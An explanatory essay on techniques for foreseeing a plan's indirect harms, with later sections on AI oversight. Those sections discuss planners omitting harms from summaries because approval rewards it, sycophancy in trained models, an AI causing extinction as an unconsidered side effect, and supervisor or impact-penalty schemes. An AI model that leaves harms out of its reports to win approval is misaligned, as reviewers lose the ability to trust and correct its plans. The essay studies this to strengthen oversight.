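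An analyst can also fix whether one event happens to see how much depends on it. Bus use has a 19 percent chance of falling if nobody copies the plan and a 32 percent chance if copying is certain. The second figure is lower than the 50 percent in the table, mainly because the program processes events in random order, so copying often comes too late to affect the buses. If copying always came first, the figure would be 45 percent. Anyone who relies on the results therefore needs to know how the program orders events.

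Experts may instead give initial probabilities that already account for the other events, but then their estimates must be consistent with each other. If one event has a 50 percent chance and another a 60 percent chance, the chance of the first given the second must be between 17 and 83 percent. Gordon considers one of the method's main benefits to be what experts learn by finding and resolving contradictions between their estimates.

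Cross-impact analysis needs a separate judgement of each event's effect on every other event, which means 90 judgements for ten events and 1,560 for forty. Gordon remarks that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". The method considers events only in pairs, so it could miss a harm that arises only when three changes combine. It also leaves out any influence that isn't on the list of events. It is therefore mainly useful for working out how consequences interact after someone has found them another way.

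### Causal loops and simulation

A causal-loop diagram links causes to effects with arrows and focuses on chains that return to their starting point. The delivery plan could create a reinforcing loop, in which a change leads to more of the same. More deliveries would delay more residents, who might then avoid shopping trips and order more online. The plan could also create a balancing loop, which works against the change. The extra traffic would slow deliveries, which would put customers off ordering.

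The diagram doesn't show which loop is stronger or when. System dynamics, which Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s, turns such diagrams into equations that a computer can run. If *D* is the average delay to each resident in seconds, a very simple model is

next year's delay = *D* × (1.3 − *D*/300).

The reinforcing loop alone would increase the delay by 30 percent a year. The balancing loop lowers that growth rate by one percentage point for every three seconds of delay.

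| Years after the start | Delay if customers react to slow deliveries at once | Delay if they take three years to react |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 62 seconds | 73 seconds |
| 10 | 83 seconds | 112 seconds |
| 15 | 89 seconds | 84 seconds |

In the first version, the delay levels off at 90 seconds, which would cost residents about $469 million a year instead of the $156 million in the original example. In the second, the delay overshoots before falling back. A group drawing arrows on a whiteboard probably wouldn't predict either result.

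The usual mistake is to trust a precise curve drawn from guesses. If the reinforcing loop added 20 percent a year instead of 30, the delay would level off at 60 seconds. A modeller should change the uncertain numbers one at a time and report which ones change the result.

Scenario planning uses stories instead of equations. The planner picks two major uncertainties, such as whether online shopping keeps growing and whether the city adds bus lanes, describes the four futures they produce, and asks how the plan would turn out in each. This is a good way to expose assumptions, but people may start to treat the four stories as the only possibilities.

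### Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, the leader tells a team that its project has failed badly. Each member silently writes down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article, partly because it lets people raise problems they would normally not mention.

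In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. Klein's article cited the experiment and said that imagining an event had already happened improved people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". *The premortem*, a review of the research, points out that the experimenters didn't assess whether the reasons were correct or even good.

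A project can also succeed and still do a lot of harm. The delivery firm could run a pre-mortem, hear about broken vans and angry drivers' unions, fix every problem, and still delay 5 million residents. A better prompt for finding harm to other people would be: "It is five years from now. The plan saved the firm all the money it hoped for, and residents are demanding that the city stop it. Why?" The experiments on pre-mortems haven't tested this prompt.

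### More items or better decisions

Most research on these methods measures how many ideas people produce or how confident they feel. Evidence that the predicted effects later happened, or that using the method improved a decision, would be more useful to a reviewer.

In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and a colleague, 178 students assessed a plan for responding to swine flu. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. Their confidence then recovered most after they wrote down solutions. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also reports that, among 53 students, a pre-mortem reduced confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task. Neither result shows that the students' judgement improved, since losing confidence in a good plan is a mistake. Klein had also promoted the method he helped to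 test.

EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, examined 39 pre-mortems at one site for *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*. The pre-mortems produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each. Of the 425 risks that went into project registers, 74 percent came from the pre-mortems and the rest from later reviews. EFCOG concluded that pre-mortems were far more efficient than other techniques. However, the pre-mortem always came first, so it could pick up the obvious risks, and later reviews were credited only with what it had missed. EFCOG didn't report how many of the risks materialised.

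The best evidence that pre-mortems find real problems comes from an experiment with 101 programme managers and engineers, published in 2016. Small teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo, using either a pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming. The plan came from a real project, so a panel could check whether each team had listed the unexpected problems that actually arose. According to *The premortem*, the pre-mortem teams found more of these problems and also listed more risks that the panel rated both creative and plausible. Gallop's dissertation on the experiment, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, describes the pre-mortem as superior in three of its statistical tests, but the experiment covered only one historical case.

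Teams don't always act on the problems they find. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied ten teams, which gave an average of 17.8 reasons why their games might fail. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams simplified their designs. In timed field exercises with 52 Army cadets, however, teams committed fewer fouls after a pre-mortem than after the standard military planning process, and took no longer to plan. In a 2015 study of scenario planning, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues found that experts who had considered several scenarios leaned towards more flexible investments, although this doesn't show that those investments turned out better.

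The other methods have less support. Glenn mentions a futurist who uses a futures wheel whenever a planning session gets stuck and finds that it gets the session moving again. Gordon admits that cross-impact analysis relies on an "unproved" assumption that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones. For now, a pre-mortem is the best-supported use of half a day of a team's time, and a wheel takes little enough effort to be worth trying.

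### Language models as list-makers

A language model can fill all three rings of a futures wheel in minutes. *AHA!* (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) examined 4,113 descriptions of possible harm from five uses of AI, written by online workers and a language model. The workers and the model together produced more varied examples than either did alone. In 2024, Zijie Wang and colleagues tested *Farsight*, a tool that uses a language model to show people building AI applications what harms those applications might cause. After using it, participants were better at identifying harms without help.

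Both studies used models much weaker than those available in 2026, and neither checked whether the harms later occurred. Checking is now most of the work. A model may produce 258 consequences with almost no effort, but an expert who spent ten minutes on each would need 43 hours. Many of the consequences would probably be generic, such as "public trust may decline", which is true of almost any plan and gives the expert nothing to measure.

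Old cases are hard to use for testing whether a model can predict a plan's indirect effects, because the model's training data may include the results. A model trained on accounts of eggshell thinning will list it as a risk of DDT, and telling it to answer as if it were 1945 is unlikely to prevent that. A fair test requires plans whose results became known only after the model's training ended.

A planner can get a rough idea of what is missing by comparing two lists made independently. If one list has *a* effects, the other has *b*, and *m* appear on both, then

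estimated total = *a* × *b* / *m*.

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same formula can estimate how many effects of a plan have been missed. Suppose a team of engineers lists 40 real effects and a language model lists 60, with 20 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 60 / 20 = 120. Together the lists contain 80 different effects, so about 40 are still missing.

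The estimate will be too low if both lists tend to miss the same consequences. This is likely when two language models write the lists, because they often make the same mistakes, and when harms are diffuse, because everybody finds those hard to notice. So the second list should come from people in a different position, such as bus drivers or residents.

### Six fields for a summary

The reviewer still needs a short document. Six fields would cover most of the omissions found with these methods and in the earlier examples. The fields might read as follows for the delivery plan, with further invented details.

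| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number affected and total harm | 5 million residents lose about two hours each a year: 10.4 million hours, or about $156 million |
| Who loses most | 60 parking attendants lose $20,000 each, with no compensation |
| Other plans assumed | No other firm does this. If three rivals of the same size do, the delay could reach two minutes |
| Responses assumed | Orders stay the same. If they grow, the delay could reach 90 seconds within about 15 years |
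| Baseline year | 2026 traffic. Trips across the city already take four minutes longer than in 2010 |
| Searched for but not found | No serious delay to ambulances in 300 trial runs. Nobody examined air quality |

The last field shows whether anyone looked for a harm before reporting none, which a blank space would leave unclear. Here, someone checked for harm to ambulance service and found none, but nobody checked air quality. The field should also record how thorough the search was, because even 300 runs without a serious delay are compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent, which could mean many patients in a large city.

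The planner can't fill in "other plans assumed" alone if rivals keep their plans secret. A regional assessment would help, if there is one. Otherwise the honest entry is "unknown", followed by what would happen if others did what the plan proposes.

A ministry could test the format by giving some reviewers old plans with the six fields and others the same plans without them. The plans would have to be obscure enough that the reviewers didn't know their outcomes. The ministry should count how often each group approved harmful plans and rejected good ones.

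### Box-ticking, length and false alarms

People required to fill in a field may write something meaningless. US agencies have often simply stated that a rule would not harm children or minorities, and federal land managers have frequently discussed cumulative effects without saying how they assessed them. The same could happen with the six fields. Each entry should therefore contain either a number with its source or the words "not examined", so that the reviewer at least knows about the gap.

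Numerical predictions can still be inaccurate. In 1991, Ralf Buckley compared testable predictions in Australian environmental impact statements with what later happened. Their average accuracy was 44 percent, where 100 would be a perfect match, and 33 percent when the impact was worse than predicted. Buckley could make this comparison only because some of the statements contained predictions precise enough to test and someone had kept measuring the impacts. A summary could make such checks easier by naming a date on which someone will compare its figures with the result.

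A summary can also be too long. Final impact statements published in the United States between 2013 and 2018 averaged more than 600 pages, according to the Council on Environmental Quality. If a planner puts all 258 items from a futures wheel into the summary, the important effects will again be hard to find. The full list belongs in an annex, with a short reason for each item the planner dropped. The summary should contain only the effects that are large in total or fall very heavily on someone, plus any potentially severe effect that nobody has been able to rule out.

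This leaves the planner in charge of what to drop, and a planner who wants approval has a reason to drop too much. An independent checker could check a random sample of the dropped items. If the planner dropped 250 items and 1 of the 20 sampled belonged in the summary, the best guess is that about 12 of the 250 did. With such a small sample, though, the number could be anywhere from one to about sixty, so the checker could check more of the dropped items before the reviewer decides.

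## Whether superhuman planners would foresee and report these effects

A checker who samples the effects that a planner dropped can't find one that the planner never listed. A more capable planner would presumably write a better list. But an effect has to get through four steps before it can change a reviewer's decision:

1. Prediction: the planner works out that the plan would cause the effect.
2. Planning: the planner takes the effect into account when it chooses what to propose.
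3. Reporting: the summary includes the effect.
4. Understanding: the reviewer grasps what the effect is and how much it matters.

Suppose each step succeeds 90 percent of the time when the ones before it have succeeded. The chance that an important effect gets all the way to the reviewer is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. Perfect prediction would raise this only to 0.73. If a planner with perfect foresight reported only half of what mattered, the chance would fall to about 0.41. The reviewer would learn more from a planner that predicted 70 percent of the important effects and reported all of them (0.57). (A planner could also report an effect that it had ignored in planning, but it would have less reason to bring it up.)

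### What AI forecasters can predict

AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters at predicting events a few weeks or months ahead. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth. Entrants in the forecasting tournament made predictions four months ahead, on questions such as how much Brent crude would cost and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres.

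ForecastBench, a continuing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A program generates its dataset questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and its market questions come from prediction markets and similar sites. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

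In a newer comparison, people and AIs made their forecasts at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points.

These results may overstate how well a forecaster could predict the effects of an unfamiliar plan, because ForecastBench supplies the current market price with its market questions, and an agent's new plan has no such price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market price by August.

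A reviewer also needs a forecast that compares what would happen with the plan and without it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why this is harder than answering an ordinary conditional question, such as how likely a weak economy is if the Democrats win an election. A weak economy might help the Democrats win and then continue, so the answer could be "very likely" even if their winning did no harm. About a year before the essay, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on unconditional ones. An AI could try to isolate the cause by forecasting every combination of the other relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for a computer. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how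 well it works.

### Forecasts over decades

Good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them over several years. The essay mentions only one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, and its forecasters were human.

Training is difficult for the same reason. In 25 years, a forecaster can make predictions, check them and adjust 75 times on four-month questions, but only once on 25-year questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that practice on short questions might teach bad habits. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice about the next month but may be bad advice about the next thirty years. AI progress may be an example, since the leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year.

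Feedback is also one-sided, because if a planner predicts serious harm and the reviewer rejects the plan, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Many predictions about slow changes can never be clearly checked. Tournament organisers can look up the price of oil, but they would struggle to settle whether a government had become less responsive to its citizens.

Better data and more computing power may extend a forecast only slightly. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small errors keep multiplying. If they double every *d* days, a forecast remains useful for

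*d* × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

days. Weather forecasts become no better than chance after about 15 days. With a doubling time of two days, that would mean errors could grow about 180-fold before the forecast became useless. Measuring today's weather ten times more accurately would then add less than a week.

A published forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose 10 percent of the traders in a street market would leave if the city moved it, and one more would leave for every two departures in the official forecast. If the city forecast 10 percent, 15 percent would leave. The only correct forecast is 20 percent, because 10 + 20/2 = 20, but publishing it would double the number who left compared with publishing no forecast. The planner could avoid this by telling only the reviewer, but then the traders wouldn't know how many of them were expected to leave.

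These limits affect some omitted effects more than others. Totals and averages are often easier to predict than individual events. For example, a forecaster who can't predict the weather on a particular day six months away can still predict that July will be warmer than January. Predicting the delivery delays and the tenth mine's effect on its stream takes arithmetic and good records more than foresight. The limits matter most for institutional change and for chains of reactions, where one decision can alter everything after it.

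### Effects the planner never considers

A planner might be able to predict an effect but never do so, because its task doesn't require it to. The alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022), in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, compares this to the extinction of the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people were building things nearby, probably without thinking about the flower at all. He argues that an AI could similarly kill everyone as a side effect of some large project. An overseer who searched the AI's thoughts for a plan to kill people wouldn't find one, and would have to predict the consequences of a very complicated project without the AI's help.

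A commenter called Buck suggested asking the AI whether people would be happy with the outcome of its plan. He thought a capable AI could usually answer this, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate. johnswentworth replied that nobody knows how to train an AI to look up the answer in its model of the world instead of producing the kind of answer its training favours. The question also misses effects that people won't notice but would hate if they did.

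Donald Hobson objected that a superhuman AI would track every consequence that might affect its goals, and that human extinction surely would affect them. The reply was "Lazy data structures," a programming term for structures whose contents the computer works out only when they are needed. Rohin Shah and Kaj Sotala made a stronger objection, that an AI taking over the world would have to think about people at some point because people could try to stop it.

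That answer is good for extinction but poor for diffuse harm, because the 5 million residents who each lose thirty seconds won't fight the delivery firm, and most won't know it is responsible. A planner can therefore leave them out of its calculations and still carry out the plan perfectly.

### A penalty for changing things

Researchers have tried to discourage side effects without listing them all in advance. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) defines a side effect as any change a plan causes in the real world that the goal didn't explicitly call for. In the paper's example, a robot truck whose goal is to reach a factory leaks oil on the way, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon.

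When engineers write a planner's model of the world by hand, they usually write the goal with it, so the two fit together. A model learned from data may contain many facts that the person setting the goal doesn't know, which makes an incomplete goal more likely. But if the model includes facts about oil, the planner can notice an oil leak and clean it up even though nobody mentioned it.

The simplest method they describe is to change as few facts as possible. As a penalty, this could be

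score = benefit − *λ* × number of facts changed

where *λ* is the price of each change. Suppose an AI wants to make ten thousand tiny changes that look harmless but are catastrophic in combination, as in the LessWrong thought experiment. The plan promises a benefit of $2 million. With *λ* at $300, the penalty is $3 million, so the AI drops the plan, although nobody has worked out which combination is dangerous. Submitting the changes as ten thousand separate plans wouldn't help, because each would bring $200 and cost $300. (A limit of 100 changes per plan would be easy to evade in this way.)

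The penalty would also block a plan to repaint ten thousand park benches for the same benefit. If the model includes a fact for the catastrophe, such as whether the city's water is safe to drink, the catastrophic plan changes 10,001 facts instead of 10,000, which adds only $300 to its penalty. Poisoning the reservoir by opening one valve would change two facts, for a penalty of $600. Engineers could set a much higher penalty for making the water unsafe, but they would then have to decide in advance which facts matter.

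Diffuse harm may escape the penalty altogether. If the model records whether each resident gets to work on time, a thirty-second delay may not change any of those 5 million facts. Klassen and colleagues also describe a penalty for making other agents' goals unreachable. This would protect the beaver but would miss the delay, because every resident can still get to work.

### A supervisor with the planner's data

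A planner that has predicted an effect and taken it into account may still leave it out of the summary. In *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, a conversation from December 2022, Paul Christiano explains to Gabriel Alfour how a second AI, the supervisor, might prevent this. It would work roughly like this:

1. The planner proposes actions, and people pick a random sample to evaluate.
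2. The supervisor, which sees all the same data as the planner, answers people's questions about the consequences.
3. People use those answers to score the actions.
4. Training makes the planner more likely to propose the kind of action that scored well.

Training rewards the supervisor for accurate answers instead of successful plans. The supervisor shares most of its neural network with the planner, so it could in principle use whatever the planner has learned. If it did, it should give a low score to any action that the planner correctly predicts people would dislike on reflection.

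Alfour asked how a supervisor could learn to judge plans that were more complex and dangerous than any in its training. Christiano replied by asking why the planner would be able to handle such plans if the supervisor couldn't. This is a fair reply, but the planner and the supervisor learn from different feedback. Ramana Kumar commented in the other discussion that it is much easier to check whether an AI got something done than whether people are happy with everything that followed. A planner that designs power stations can learn from the electricity they produce, whereas a supervisor learns from people's judgements about its answers, and those people may not know the right answer.

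Christiano recognises this difficulty, and said his research was about cases in which the planner implicitly understands something but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding in its answers. He and Alfour also agreed that, in principle, an AI working with something as simple as pencil and paper could end up disempowering everyone without representing that fact internally. The supervisor would then have nothing to look up. So the proposal would help most with effects that the planner knows about but doesn't mention, and least with effects it never worked out.

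It also helps only if somebody asks the right question. Another commenter, William_S, suggested rewarding an AI for criticism that makes people unhappy with a plan's likely outcome. Such a critic would have a reason to mention the delay to residents without being asked. As he pointed out, it might also turn people against good plans, so another AI would probably have to argue back.

### What speed and breadth would fix

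Many omitted effects were hard to see only because nobody had time to read enough documents. An AI agent could read every application to open a mine in a catchment, keep a running total and put it in each new summary. Forecasting companies already use agents for this kind of reading. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with Preseen, says Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and, for another, monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

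Forecasts have also become much cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Forecasts for all 258 consequences on a three-ring futures wheel would cost about $2.6 million from people and, at $5 each, about $1,300 from an AI. Most would probably be for trivial effects, but that hardly matters at the AI's price.

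A computer could also check combinations that a person can't. With ten thousand changes, a program that checked a million combinations a second would finish all the pairs in 50 seconds, compared with 19 months for a reviewer, and all the groups of three in about two days. Groups of four would take 13 years, so checking every combination would be impractical beyond groups of three, but a planner that understood how the changes interact could skip most of them.

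The planner could also help the reviewer understand its findings in ways a printed summary can't. It could answer follow-up questions, compare 10.4 million lost hours with a quantity the reviewer knows, or rerun its forecast with three rival firms copying the plan. If a city's departments all used such planners and shared their plans, the planners could easily report most of the cumulative effects that project reviews now miss.

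### What approval would reward

The same planner might learn to say less. Suppose reviewers approve 90 percent of plans whose summaries mention no harm to outsiders and 60 percent of those that mention some. If training gives the planner one point for each approval, leaving out the harm gains it 0.3 points on average. To cancel this, an auditor who catches a share *q* of omissions would have to take away at least

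0.3 / *q*

points for each one. If auditors catch one omission in twenty, the penalty has to be 6 points. For a harm that appears decades later and is hard to trace, they might catch one in a thousand, and the penalty would have to be 300. The planner needn't intend to deceive anyone, because training would favour summaries that leave out the harm whatever the reason for the omission.

Approval has distorted AI systems' answers in simpler settings. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering, and said that extra training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. Neither case involved plan summaries. Developers could also reward disclosure, but they would have to do so deliberately, and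 their customers may prefer a more agreeable system.

An honest planner still has to decide which effects are worth listing, and it can't do that from a forecast alone. Hobson imagined an AI that removes all the oxygen from the atmosphere and has human extinction on its list of side effects, "along with many things no human would ever consider". An AI with a perfect forecast but no idea what people care about might list the end of rust before human extinction.

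A planner that had learned from human writing wouldn't make that mistake, but it would still face questions on which people disagree. One planner might count thirty-second delays, while another might agree with philosophers who think such losses don't add up. Both could predict the same 10.4 million hours of delay, but only the first would report them. A reviewer can't tell which planner wrote the summary unless it states its rule for including effects.

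Even if the planner reported all the effects, reviewers who are tired of approving plans or unmoved by large numbers might not understand them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests that the main challenge may now be working out how to use forecasts rather than making accurate ones.

### Testing planners on old plans

Experiments could settle some of this disagreement. Researchers could give a planner old proposals, with only the documents that existed at the time, and compare its summaries with what later happened. The test should include plans that turned out to be harmless and limit the length of the summaries. Otherwise, a planner could get a perfect score by predicting every possible harm.

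Researchers should also measure each step separately. They could ask for the planner's complete forecast and see whether its proposal changes when they tell it about a harm. They could also compare the forecast with the summary and question reviewers about what they read. A planner that included eggshell thinning in its forecast of DDT's effects but left it out of the summary would need different training from one that never considered effects on birds.

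Any outcomes that the planner remembers from its training data will inflate its score. If it remembers what happened in a share *m* of cases and would truly foresee a share *f* of the harms in the rest, its apparent success rate is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *f*.

A planner that foresees 30 percent of harms and remembers 60 percent of famous cases would appear to foresee 72 percent of the harms in those cases. If it remembered only 5 percent of obscure cases, it would score about 34 percent on them. A large gap between famous and obscure cases therefore suggests that memory is inflating the score, unless the famous harms were also easier to predict.

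Telling the planner to ignore later events works only if it knows which of its facts date from later. *LLMs Don’t Know What They Know* (2026) presents a benchmark of this ability for researchers who test investment strategies on past data. Hiding later web pages isn't enough either, because it can't remove what a model learned in training. Prime's *Бывшие соратники Маска разработали технологию прогнозирования будущего ИИ* (2026) describes an archive from the company Epochal that lets an AI search the internet as it was on a chosen date. The company says that an AI's answers to 347 questions hardly changed when it answered them again weeks later using the archive. This suggests that the archive hides later pages well.

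A cleaner solution is to train a model only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, did this with text from before 1931. They gave the model nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how surprising it found each one, as

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length in bytes.

The model's surprise at descriptions of events rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is only an early attempt to measure foresight, and unfamiliar words could also make a description surprising. The training data also included some later text, as shown by the model's ability to identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name New Deal laws.

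The model is also far too weak to stand in for a superhuman planner. When Levine and colleagues tested whether it could learn programming from a few examples, it could write only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. A much stronger model would need more text than they had collected, and old text is limited. Still, they think they can gather over a trillion tokens (pieces of words), which they expect to be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

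Games are another way to avoid the problem of memory. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it through again to see what the decision caused, which nobody can do with a real city. But the game contains only the kinds of harm its designers programmed.

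For now, researchers can't test strong planners on effects that take decades to appear. When they test the best current models on plans approved after the models' training ended, they can check only effects that appear within months. They can check effects that took fifty years by using models trained only on old text, but those models can't plan well.
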